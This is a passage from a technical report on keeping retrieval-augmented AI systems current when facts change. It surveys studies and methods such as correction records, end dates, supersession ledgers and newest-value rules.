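**Boosting** adds a fixed bonus to the score of trusted texts. A bonus of 0.05 raises the correction from 0.81 to 0.86, above the competing document at 0.84. It also raises the correction's score on unrelated questions. In the earlier example, the question about the forestry agency had a similarity of 0.86 to the record about Ruiz. The bonus raises that record's score to 0.91, which would outrank a correct forestry record at 0.90. One misplaced record does little harm in a top-5, but several hundred boosted corrections about similar posts could push the right text out of the results. Boosting a whole source is riskier, since the water agency's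 own website probably still has press releases that name Chen.

**Pinning** puts the correction in the context for every question, so it never competes with other documents. This suits a handful of important corrections. At 30 tokens each, 1,000 pinned corrections would add 30,000 tokens to every question. They could also disturb unrelated answers, as IKE's demonstrations did for Llama 3.1 8B. The operator can instead limit pinning to questions that contain certain words, such as the agency's name, but the correction is then left out when users call the agency something else.

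If several phrasings of a correction are stored as keys to one record, the retriever can rank the correction by whichever phrasing best matches the query. If the software stores them as separate texts instead, five phrasings of one correction can fill the whole top-5 and push out the passage on where Ruiz studied. Separate copies are also harder to maintain. When Ruiz leaves, any phrasing that the operator forgets to update will compete with the updated ones.

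**A separate store** contains only corrections, and the software searches it before the archive. The software might reserve one of the five places for the best correction and fill the other four from the archive. Old pages that name Chen can then no longer keep the correction out, however many there are. This is the most direct answer to crowding, but it again requires choosing a matching threshold. If the threshold is too loose, the reserved place goes to an irrelevant correction. The software should also search the archive after finding a correction, or it will miss everything the correction leaves out. The four archive passages may still name Chen, so the model will often have to choose between the correction and passages that contradict it.

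A correction's priority becomes a problem once the correction is out of date. If Ruiz resigns and the archive fills with articles about a successor, a boosted or pinned record will keep supplying Ruiz's name to the model. The operator therefore needs to set a review date for each such record and remove its priority if nobody has confirmed it by then.

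## Whether the model uses a correction it has retrieved

Even after the search has put the record about Luis Ruiz in the model's context, the model may answer "Ana Chen", either because it learned her name in training or because another retrieved text names her. Tests of these two situations give quite different results, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

### Two kinds of conflict

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out two terms from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the knowledge in the weights, while in an inter-context conflict, different texts in the context contradict each other.

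If the record about Ruiz is the only retrieved text, it conflicts only with the weights. If the context also contains a 2024 press release about Chen, the record conflicts with the press release too, and the press release agrees with the weights. Outdated facts often produce this double conflict, because the archive still contains pages like those the model learned the old answer from. Details the model invented rarely produce it, since few documents repeat them.

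A model's weights can also contain conflicting facts. A model trained on texts from after March 2026 may have learned both names. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four open-weight models preferred an outdated fact even though they could also produce the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. The researchers needed to know the right answers to find the cases, and their automatic detector did little better than chance. An operator therefore can't count on spotting this problem in advance, but a date in the record may help the model give the newer fact.

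### Early tests against the weights

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the name that answered a question with another name in the supporting passage. Models of that time tended to give the memorised answer instead of the one in the altered passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues revised this finding in 2024. They attributed the models' reliance on memorised answers to the crude swaps and found that models readily accepted contradictory evidence when it was coherent and convincing.

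In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both good and bad uses of context by separating cases where only the context was right from cases where only the model's own answer was right.

| Model | Followed the context when only the context was right | Followed the context when only the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% |
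| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

All five models accepted correct context at similar rates, between 84% and 90%, but differed much more in how often they accepted incorrect context. A model that follows nearly every correction may therefore also follow nearly every outdated page.

### When an outdated document replaces a right answer

Ahmed and colleagues, who tested the date-based re-ranker described earlier, also measured what happens when the context contains only an outdated text. They used 317 questions whose answers had been reversed, 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For each question, the old and new answers both have a dated official source. One of the legal questions concerns the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

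Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without any documents. They then added one outdated text and asked again. If E is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents, the harm rate is

harm rate = (questions in E that the model gets wrong after reading the outdated text) / (all questions in E)

The harm rate includes only questions that the model would otherwise have got right. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had 51 such medical questions and got 19 of them wrong after reading the outdated text, a harm rate of 37.3%.

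The outdated texts were brief statements of the old recommendation with its year. The researchers varied the heading above the statement and whether the prompt told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge. These are the harm rates on the medical questions:

| Heading and instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37.3% | 30.2% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 60.8% | 34.0% |
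| Neutral heading, instruction to follow | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| "Most current" heading, instruction to follow | 76.5% | 66.0% |

Under the neutral heading, adding the instruction led each model to give 19 more wrong answers and corrected no existing errors. Calling the text "most current" affected Qwen when there was no instruction, but had no clear effect on Llama.

Outside medicine, the harm rates under the neutral heading were 29–44% for Qwen and 15–17% for Llama. With the instruction and the "most current" heading, the rates were 35–62% for Qwen and 20–42% for Llama. Larger models did not consistently have lower harm rates. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of 64 correct answers about medicine, but only 7 of 42 correct answers about software.

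GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without documents. One outdated text then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. These smaller samples give only rough rates, but they show that the medical result does not carry over to every subject.

Ahmed and colleagues also replaced the outdated medical texts with matching current ones. Six Qwen and Llama models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, then correctly answered 97–100% of the questions they had previously got wrong. None of their right answers became wrong. This experiment is the closest to an operator's correction with no conflicting text retrieved, since the weights encoded the wrong answers and the only retrieved text was right. However, the prompt included an instruction to follow the document, so the rate might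 be lower without it.

Recognising that a text is out of date doesn't always stop a model from using it. When asked separately about each text's status, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When another prompt told it to follow the document, it answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly using texts it had labelled superseded. Qwen2.5 7B labelled most of the outdated texts "uncertain" and followed many of them anyway.

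### Dates and end dates

The year on a document shows when it was written, but not when its claim stopped being true. Ahmed and colleagues tested this distinction on 50 reversals with clear end dates in official sources. They showed a model the same old text twice, changing only the question's stated date, and had it choose between the old answer and the new one. The old answer was still right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one.

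Each model's score was its applicability gap, the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A model whose answers don't depend on the date scores 0, and one that always switches at the right time scores 1. In some versions, the prompt also included a sentence or small table showing when the old evidence stopped applying.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
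|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With an explicit end date, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly on all 50 questions. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 47 with the sentence and on all 50 with the table. The smaller models improved too, but still failed on most questions.

Models did poorly with dates alone partly because they lacked information. A model given only a December 2026 current date and a 2023 page that names Chen can't infer that her term ended in March 2026 unless its weights contain that fact. The experiment therefore shows how much an operator can gain by writing down the end date, but it doesn't prove that models are bad at comparing dates.

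The date of the question also matters. In the two large models, copying the internal activity at that date from the prompt where the old answer was right into the prompt where it was wrong almost completely restored the preference for the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's own date had almost no effect. An operator who relies on end dates should therefore make sure the context also contains today's date.

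### Plausible documents and newer models

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They selected 86 multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

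The models chose the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer more often than the others did. Overall, the models chose the document's answer more often than they chose the false answers in two older collections of conflicts. In one of those collections, FaithEval, the claims were so obviously false that the models mostly rejected them.

Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict to the user. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, and many chat applications hide the reasoning by default. Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict.

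Luo and colleagues then asked the models to use the same documents in tasks such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more tasks than the other models, especially when the document was formal and detailed. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim.

These documents were all false, so the models were wrong to accept them, but a true document reporting Ruiz's appointment can also conflict with what a model learned in training. An ordinary change of director is plausible, and these results suggest that most models would accept it, often without telling the user about the conflict. Models would probably reject a surprising correction more often. The tests used no operator instructions, and adding them might change how often a model accepts or mentions a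 correction.

### The old statement beside the new one

The harder case for an operator is a context that contains both the correction and the claim it replaces. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of the old claim. They used 74 questions about facts that had changed once in a numbered list of statements. For each question, they built two contexts of four statements:

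- **Without the old claim:** the newest statement and three unrelated ones.
- **With the old claim:** the newest statement, the obsolete one and two of the same unrelated ones.

Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B each received numbered statements, with instructions to use only those statements and to let higher-numbered ones replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the outdated claim was left out. When it was included, Qwen2.5 7B answered 33 correctly (44.6%) and Qwen3 14B answered 65 (87.8%). All 50 errors repeated the outdated answer.

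How often the model uses the record can therefore change the overall result greatly. At the earlier illustrative rates, 855 of 1,000 in-scope questions reach the model with the record. If the model used the record 97% of the time, about 829 users would get the right answer. At Qwen3 14B's rate, about 751 would, and at Qwen2.5 7B's rate, about 381 would.

Part of the effect may have come from the weights. The lists gave invented updates to real facts, so the obsolete statement was often the true one. One list first correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later named Thomas Kyd. A model that answered "Beaumarchais" could have taken the answer from the old statement, its weights or both. But the weights can't be the whole explanation, because both models answered "Kyd" when the old statement was absent.

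Poikarayil and colleagues suggest separating the two causes by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. With outdated facts, though, the two causes would realistically occur together, since the weights and the archive would both support Chen. The invented updates are less realistic in another way, because there is good reason to doubt Kyd's authorship and no comparable reason to doubt Ruiz's appointment.

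The same study found that adding more evidence made the problem worse. Qwen2.5 7B received as many BM25 results as fit within a set number of tokens. These always included the newest statement and, where one existed, the obsolete one.

| Token limit | Average number of statements | Accuracy on all 100 questions | Accuracy on the 74 with an obsolete statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45% | 25.7% |
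| 128 | 9 | 40% | 20.3% |
| 256 | 17 | 36% | 16.2% |
| 512 | 34 | 32% | 12.2% |

Passing more texts to the model can include a correction that ranked below the top-k cutoff, but it can also make the correction harder to use. With a longer list of 2,310 statements, accuracy again fell, from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512. These rates are not estimates for current assistants, because both models belong to the same family and Qwen3 ran without step-by-step reasoning.

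### What MemoryAgentBench measures

The statements in that study came from MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests for systems that store and update information over time. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, test whether such systems drop outdated facts with a task called FactConsolidation. They took pairs of facts from an existing collection, each a true fact and an altered version, placed the altered version after the true one, and joined many pairs into texts of about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. They state in the prompt that newer facts have larger serial numbers and that the newest one is right.

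With the longest text, GPT-5-mini answered 78% of the questions that need one fact and 28% of the multi-hop questions, which combine several. GPT-4o scored 60% and 5%, and a BM25 search with GPT-4o-mini scored 48% and 3%. Among commercial memory products, Mem0 scored 18% and 2%, and Zep scored 7% and 3%.

Much of the difficulty came from the length of the text. When the text grew from the shortest length to 32,000 tokens, the reasoning model o4-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 61% on single-fact questions and from 80% to 14% on multi-hop ones. The longest text did not fit in GPT-4o's context, so the system dropped the earliest parts.

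A low score seems to show that a model can't stop using outdated facts. In their audit *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Salesforce researchers Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) checked this interpretation with a simple program. It reads each statement as a subject, a relation and a value, keeps only the newest value for each subject and relation, and follows links between facts to answer multi-hop questions. It doesn't use a language model when it runs.

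The program answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly (80.25%), scoring 94% on single-fact questions and 66.5% on multi-hop ones. With the longest text, it scored 88% and 36% respectively, compared with 78% and 28% for GPT-5-mini. The program had an advantage because its 35 sentence patterns were written for this kind of list, using the shortest list as a guide. Still, most of the task evidently requires only keeping careful track of the listed facts.

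The audit also found 67 questions whose reference answers depend on facts the list had overwritten. One asks for the capital of the country where a footballer's sport began. The list first gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later replaces it with Grosseto, an Italian city. The reference answer is still New Delhi, so a system that follows the benchmark's rule gets no credit. Such questions make up about a third of the multi-hop questions for the longest text.

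Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran three language-model systems on all 800 questions and sorted the results by what their program had done. The retrieval system used BM25 with GPT-4o-mini.

| Questions | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retrieval system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program answered correctly | 642 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Current facts led to the answer, but the program missed it | 78 | 52.6% | 59.0% | 12.8% |
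| Answer depends on an overwritten fact | 67 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Program could not read a needed statement | 13 | 61.5% | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| All | 800 | 75.0% | 74.1% | 35.6% |

The 67 questions made up 8.4% of the test but accounted for 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Some of the answers that looked like failures to use an update were therefore correct under that update. Others were real failures, since the model also missed 98 questions that the program answered.

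For 496 of the 800 questions, the retrieval system fetched every statement that the program used, but it answered only 262 of them (53%) correctly. The rest look like failures to use a retrieved correction, but the audit recorded only final answers, so the cause of each error is unknown. The system gave the model ten chunks of 512 tokens, or roughly 350 statements at about 14 tokens each, so the model may have overlooked the right statement, followed an older one or combined the facts wrongly. A model has a much easier reading task when it receives a correction record with four other passages.

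### Search on fast-changing facts

Pages from a live web search are messier than numbered lists. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models with web search on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 70.1%, compared with 48.6% without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.3%.

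To find out why the two best models failed, the researchers gave them only the pages with the right evidence and asked again. If a model then succeeded, they put the other retrieved pages back. A second failure meant the other pages had distracted it. After setting aside faulty reference answers, they found that 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's involved a problem after retrieval. Search problems occurred in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's, and some failures had both kinds of problem. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main cause.

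A second experiment used fixed sets of pages with different kinds of distracting material. Some pages were outdated, and others answered a slightly different question, as a recent page about the head of one of the water agency's regional offices would. The researchers also put new dates on old pages and made up pages that contained false names.

| Pages added to the right evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
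|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus redated and fabricated pages, with sources shown | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with sources hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's accuracy by about six points, far less than the obsolete statement lowered Qwen2.5 7B's. Newer models that reason before answering appear to handle accurately dated old pages fairly well. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy did not change significantly as the number of outdated pages rose from 5 to 20. A model may therefore still use one good record when it also retrieves many old pages, though the test had only 64 questions and could have missed a modest effect.

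The models relied heavily on dates and sources. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web domains of the correct and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. A record pasted into the context without a date or source lacks information these models used to choose between conflicting pages.

Asking a model to judge each page before answering helped when the pages included fabrications and showed their sources, raising GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. When all the pages were genuine, it helped less or not at all, and GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.8%.

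### Changing how the model chooses words

Some researchers have tried to make models use retrieved texts by changing how they choose words. Before producing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, computes the scores with and without the retrieved texts and exaggerates the difference:

new score = score with texts + α × (score with texts − score without texts)

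Suppose "Chen" scores 6 without the record and 5 with it, while "Ruiz" scores 1 without it and 4 with it. Even with the record, the model would still write "Chen". With α = 1, the new scores are 5 + (5 − 6) = 4 for "Chen" and 4 + (4 − 1) = 7 for "Ruiz", so the model writes "Ruiz".

CAD addresses a conflict with the weights. It treats all the retrieved texts as one block, so if a press release in the context names Chen, CAD can raise her score as well. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a method, DCCD, that compares the texts with one another:

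1. It asks the model whether each text contains enough information to answer the question, and records the probability of "yes" as q.
2. Before each token, it computes the model's scores from each text alone. It records as c how strongly they favour a few tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It adds q and c for each text, then picks the texts with the highest and lowest sums.
4. It takes the scores from all the texts together and adds ε × (scores from the highest text − scores from the lowest text), where ε is the difference between the two sums.

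If the record about Ruiz has q = 0.9 and c = 0.8 and a canteen menu has q = 0.1 and c = 0.4, then ε is (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.2. A token that scores 5 from the record and 1 from the menu gains 1.2 × (5 − 1) = 4.8.

Li and colleagues tested DCCD on 568 questions about invented company facts, which no model could know from training. Each set of documents contained one correct document along with false, outdated and irrelevant ones. With five documents, DCCD raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B from 17.8% to 21.5%, while CAD left it at 17.8%. DCCD also raised the accuracy of Phi-3-medium from 15.0% to 20.3%. With ten documents, DCCD raised Qwen3.5 9B from 10.6% to 13.0% and Phi-3-medium from 10.9% to 12.3%.

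These gains are small, and DCCD has no direct way to choose the newer of two documents. An old press release about Chen fully answers the question, so it could score as high as the record about Ruiz. DCCD also needs access to the token scores and a separate calculation for every document at every token. An operator who rents a model usually can't use DCCD, and changing the record's wording is much easier.

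### Wording the correction

The search tests already favoured a record that names Ruiz first and then Chen, with dates. The evidence on how models use a record adds that it should state when the old answer stopped being right. It could read:

> Luis Ruiz has been director of the water agency since 1 March 2026. Ana Chen's term ended on 28 February 2026. Texts that name her as the current director do not apply after that date. Source: the agency's notice of appointment.

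The end date is the best-supported part of the record, because it raised the two large models' applicability gaps from 0.12 and 0.14 to at least 0.94. It also keeps the answer about 2024 correct, since a gap of 1 requires the model to give the old answer for the period when it was true. A bare "Luis Ruiz is the director" would probably be enough if the record were the only text, but it gives the model no basis for preferring the record to a press release that names Chen as director.

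A named source and an accurate date are more useful than a label such as "most current information", because the search models relied strongly on both. The label made one small model rely more on an outdated text but had little effect on the other, and any page can carry it, however old. Formal language and extra detail have no clear benefit.

When the operator tells the model to follow all retrieved documents, it follows outdated ones too. A narrower instruction might avoid this by telling the model to prefer correction records over conflicting texts for the dates the records state. Ahmed and colleagues did not test a narrow instruction, so this is an inference from their results with the broad one.

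They also stated the outdated text's end date when that text was the only evidence, not in a separate correction beside it. A small model may still repeat the old claim, as Qwen2.5 7B did even with a clear rule about which statement was newer. Before relying on the record, the operator should put it in the model's context with a press release that names Chen and ask the model the five test questions again.

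## Removing or marking the outdated version

Besides boosting, pinning or carefully wording a correction, an operator can explicitly record that it replaces the old claim. This record, called supersession, lets software retire the old fact, leaving it out of ordinary searches, or mark it as outdated in the text the model receives. Retiring the old fact could greatly reduce errors, since the models tested earlier on numbered statements made errors only when the obsolete statement was present.

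### A ledger with two dates

Deleting Chen's entry would be simplest, but the store would then hold no answer about 2024, and the operator couldn't undo a mistaken deletion. A two-date (bitemporal) ledger keeps every entry and records both when the fact was true and when the store accepted it. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) calls these valid time and system time. Yadav notes that database designers have separated the two since the 1980s.

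Suppose the operator entered Chen in January 2024 and learned of Ruiz's appointment on 20 March 2026. Before the correction, the ledger has one entry for the water agency's director:

| Director | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Chen | 1 June 2019 | open | 10 January 2024 | no |

After the correction, it has two:

| Director | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Retired |
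|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Chen | 1 June 2019 | 28 February 2026 | 10 January 2024 | 20 March 2026 |
| Luis Ruiz | 1 March 2026 | open | 20 March 2026 | no |

Ruiz was the director on 10 March 2026, but the store still listed Chen that day because the correction did not arrive until 20 March. An operator investigating a complaint about an old answer needs to know both who was director and whom the store listed at the time. Software that uses the arrival date as the end of Chen's term would give the wrong director for the first weeks of March.

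### MemStrata's rule

When a new text arrives, Yadav's system MemStrata takes these steps:

1. If the text repeats a stored one word for word, discard it.
2. Try to extract a triple (subject, relation, object). If that fails, pass the text to a fallback that uses similarity and a language model.
3. Look for an active entry with the same subject and relation.
4. If there is none, store the new fact. If there is one with the same object, count the text as further support for it.
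5. If there is one with a different object, close the old entry, link it to the new one and make the new one active.

Contradictions can have embeddings as similar as those of duplicates, but this doesn't affect the fifth step, which never compares embeddings. Searches cover only active entries, and the model receives the original sentence because its answers were worse when it received only triples.

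Yadav tested the rule on 90 scenarios about software projects. Each contained two sentences that differed in one value, such as a timeout of 1,800 seconds and then 3,600, followed by a question about the current value. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B answered the questions. In the table, the stale rate is the share of questions the model answered with the old value when it was not allowed to decline.

| What changed | Scenarios | Accuracy, plain retrieval | Accuracy, MemStrata | Stale rate, plain retrieval | Stale rate, MemStrata |
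|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and similar code | 30 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 35% | 0% |

Adding a re-ranker to plain retrieval raised its best accuracy only to 0.47. These scores are low partly because the model declined to answer some questions. With plain retrieval, for example, it attempted only 6 of the 20 configuration questions. When the model had to answer, accuracy was 0.63–0.85 with plain retrieval and 0.93–1.00 with MemStrata. Switching off the rule cut MemStrata's average accuracy from 0.99 to 0.33, so the improvement came from the rule. On facts that had not changed, MemStrata did about as well as plain retrieval.

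Marking alone also helped. In an earlier version of the test, the old facts carried the label "[OUTDATED]". Removing the label lowered the accuracy of retrieval with a re-ranker by 14 points and MemStrata's by 4. An operator who wants to keep an old press release searchable could therefore improve accuracy by labelling it as outdated.

The scenarios were close to ideal for the rule because they used templated sentences with a single changing value, and the rule fired on about 97% of them. On a messier set of contradictions in ordinary language, extraction succeeded on only about 44%. Yadav considered that set flawed and reported no accuracy for it.

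Retiring the outdated version helps most when a fact changes repeatedly. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 4B and 140 objects that moved around a simulated house. After one move, the model located every object, whether it read a stored current value or ten retrieved sentences. After eight moves, accuracy was still 100% with the stored value but only 25% with the retrieved sentences. The search had found the right sentences but listed them by similarity. When the model was given only the relevant sentences, in order of arrival, it scored 94.3%.

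### Letting a language model edit the store

News articles rarely state facts in templates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built ERASE, which has a language model revise the store whenever a document arrives. It first retrieves the stored facts most similar to the document, and the model sorts them into three groups. Suppose a stored fact states that Mary works in a warehouse:

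- **Reinforce:** the document describes her coming home from sorting packages, so ERASE adds a dated confirmation.
- **Keep:** the document mentions her jogging in the park, so nothing changes.
- **Make false:** the document reports that the warehouse fired her, so ERASE records the date on which the fact became false.

The model then tries to rewrite each false fact as a true one, and finally extracts new facts from the document. Rewriting lets ERASE change facts that the document doesn't mention. For example, after reading an article about Queen Elizabeth II's death, it could update a stored sentence that named her as Scotland's head of state. MemStrata's rule would need a new triple about Scotland to make that change.

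On questions about news articles and conversations, ERASE beat ordinary retrieval by 7–13 percentage points with Mixtral 8x7B and 6–10 with Llama 3 8B. Part of the improvement came from splitting documents into single facts. With Llama 3 8B, on questions about conversation facts that had changed at least twice, accuracy was 55.2% when retrieving passages, 62.0% when retrieving single facts and 65.2% with ERASE. ERASE scored slightly lower than passage retrieval on facts that had never changed, because extracting facts loses some detail.

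In a sample of 30 errors on the news questions, the most common cause was that ERASE had not retrieved an old fact that needed changing, which happened in 8 cases. In 6, it had missed a new fact during extraction. In the conversation tests, adding a document used about 42,000 tokens, compared with 1,700 for a typical question, so the method suits a store that people query far more often than they update.

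### Choosing the newest value at answer time

The third approach leaves the store unchanged and resolves the conflict after retrieval. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), a language model listed every retrieved statement that matched the question, with its serial number and answer. Ordinary code then returned the answer with the highest serial number.

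They used the single-fact questions of FactConsolidation, the numbered-list task described earlier, and gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten retrieved statements in each condition.

| Method | Average over four lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists candidates, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

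Most of the gain came from listing the candidates first, since code was only two points better than a model at picking from the list. However, the direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing. Using code also lets an operator test the rule and inspect each choice.

The method lost its advantage on 45 questions about realistic chat histories, answering 26 correctly compared with 29 for direct answering. One question it got wrong was about the previous value, which the method can't supply because it returns the newest one. It also needs reliable serial numbers or dates.

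These approaches differ in how many users an extraction error can affect. If Reddy and Challaram's model misses Ruiz's record, one user gets a wrong answer, whereas every later user may get one if MemStrata or ERASE retires that record by mistake.

### When the software retires the wrong fact

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes. The study gave models about ten statements per question, some outdated, and compared keeping them all with dropping those labelled outdated. On 204 questions, when the labels were correct, dropping the outdated statements raised scores by 18.6 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 23.0 for a Claude Sonnet model. When each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, dropping the statements labelled outdated lowered all three models' scores by about 18 points.

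Dropping a current fact did more harm than keeping an old one. At an error rate of 20%, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18.0 points from filtering if all the errors were outdated facts wrongly kept, but only 4.7 if they were current facts wrongly dropped. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points when the errors were outdated facts kept and lost 3.3 when they were current facts dropped.

Marking the statements was no safer than dropping them. With correct labels, GPT-4o-mini gained 15.7 points from marking and 18.1 from dropping. With the worst labels, it lost about 12 points either way, because a wrong label turns the model away from the right statement. Vinayaka recommends keeping all statements, without labels, unless the operator has checked on similar data how often the software drops facts needed to answer questions.

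An operator who writes the record about Ruiz by hand knows which entry it replaces, so the results with correct labels are the better guide. Software that reads a news feed unsupervised could be closer to the other end. It can fail in several ways:

- **Different names.** If one entry uses the water agency's full name and another its initials, the rule treats them as two subjects and Chen's entry stays active. In Yang (2026), *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, systems with fixed rules passed at most 5% of tests in which an identifier's spelling or spacing varied, and none in which a name appeared in two scripts. Using a language model at the moment of updating raised the overall pass rate from about 70% to 93–94%, excluding the tests of sentences that carry two facts. Each case then took about 2.3 seconds instead of under 0.2.
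- **Two facts in one sentence.** Retiring "Ana Chen is the director and chairs the flood committee" also hides the committee post, which she may still hold.
- **Passing mentions.** In one chat history that Qin and Lu used, a user's new figure of $400,000 appeared only in an aside about looking forward to owning a home. The 4B model that extracted facts missed it.
- **Values that change back.** If Chen returned as director, software could treat the news as a repeat of her old entry and keep Ruiz. A date-ordering rule in Vinayaka's study made this mistake. MemStrata's first step could too, if it also compares new texts with retired ones.
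- **Merged relations.** On questions that needed two facts, GPT-4o-mini often grouped statements about different relations together. Keeping only the newest in each group cut accuracy from 9% to 4%. Extracting the facts for each part of the question separately turned the loss into a gain.

Such errors can outweigh the benefit. On 78 questions about updates in natural conversations, Qin and Lu's system scored 52.6% when it answered from current values that the 4B model had stored in advance, and 69.2% when it retrieved the original messages. A 35B extractor raised the first score to 61.5%, but many old values remained under slightly different keys.

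### Hard cases for the newest-wins rule

A water agency has one director but several board members. If the rule applied to both relations, adding a board member would retire the entry for the previous one. The operator can list the relations that allow only one value at a time and apply the rule only to those.

Qin and Lu saw the same problem when their software dropped the earlier of any two retrieved messages that seemed to update each other. On 500 questions, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. It nearly halved, from 29.3% to 15.2%, on questions that combine several values, such as how many films a user has watched. When a 35B model decided from the question alone whether to drop anything, overall accuracy returned to 51.8% and there were still fewer stale answers than with no dropping.

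Some values differ because each is correct under a different condition, such as a visitor centre's summer and winter opening hours. *MemConflict* (2026) tests these cases separately from real updates and from claims that can't both be right. A ledger needs a field for the condition, or the system will treat one season's hours as outdated when the other's are added.

**A newer source can be wrong.** Under MemStrata's rule, a careless article in April 2026 that called Chen the director would retire the correction. Wang describes four ways to settle a contradiction, using a patient's record that first lists penicillin and later amoxicillin. The software can keep the later entry, compare the confidence attached to each, wait for a clinician to confirm, or apply a fixed policy such as the hospital's list of approved drugs. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares the strength of the evidence first, uses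 recency only to break ties, and asks a language model last. For the water agency, the operator could let only official notices close an entry and hold everything else for review.

Because some wrong updates will get through, the operator also needs a way to reverse them. Qin and Lu falsely told their system that an object had moved, then retracted the claim without repeating the object's true location. The system restored the old value in every case when that value had been kept and linked to its replacement, but never when it had been deleted. Graphiti, the dated ledger used by the memory product Zep, kept the old value but never restored it, because it had no operation for reopening a closed entry.

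If two equally reliable reports name different directors, retiring either is a guess. Qin and Lu's system can mark the entry as contested, keep both values visible and resolve the conflict when evidence arrives. In 140 trials with two conflicting reports about an object's location, it flagged the conflict every time. After a later check settled the question, it answered correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept all the text. The reports were short and templated, which made the conflicts easy to detect.

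A model that sees both names should tell the user about the dispute or ask for more information. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that, on unresolvable conflicts, the models it tested were weakest at asking for clarification. The contested entry could therefore include the sentence the operator wants users to see.

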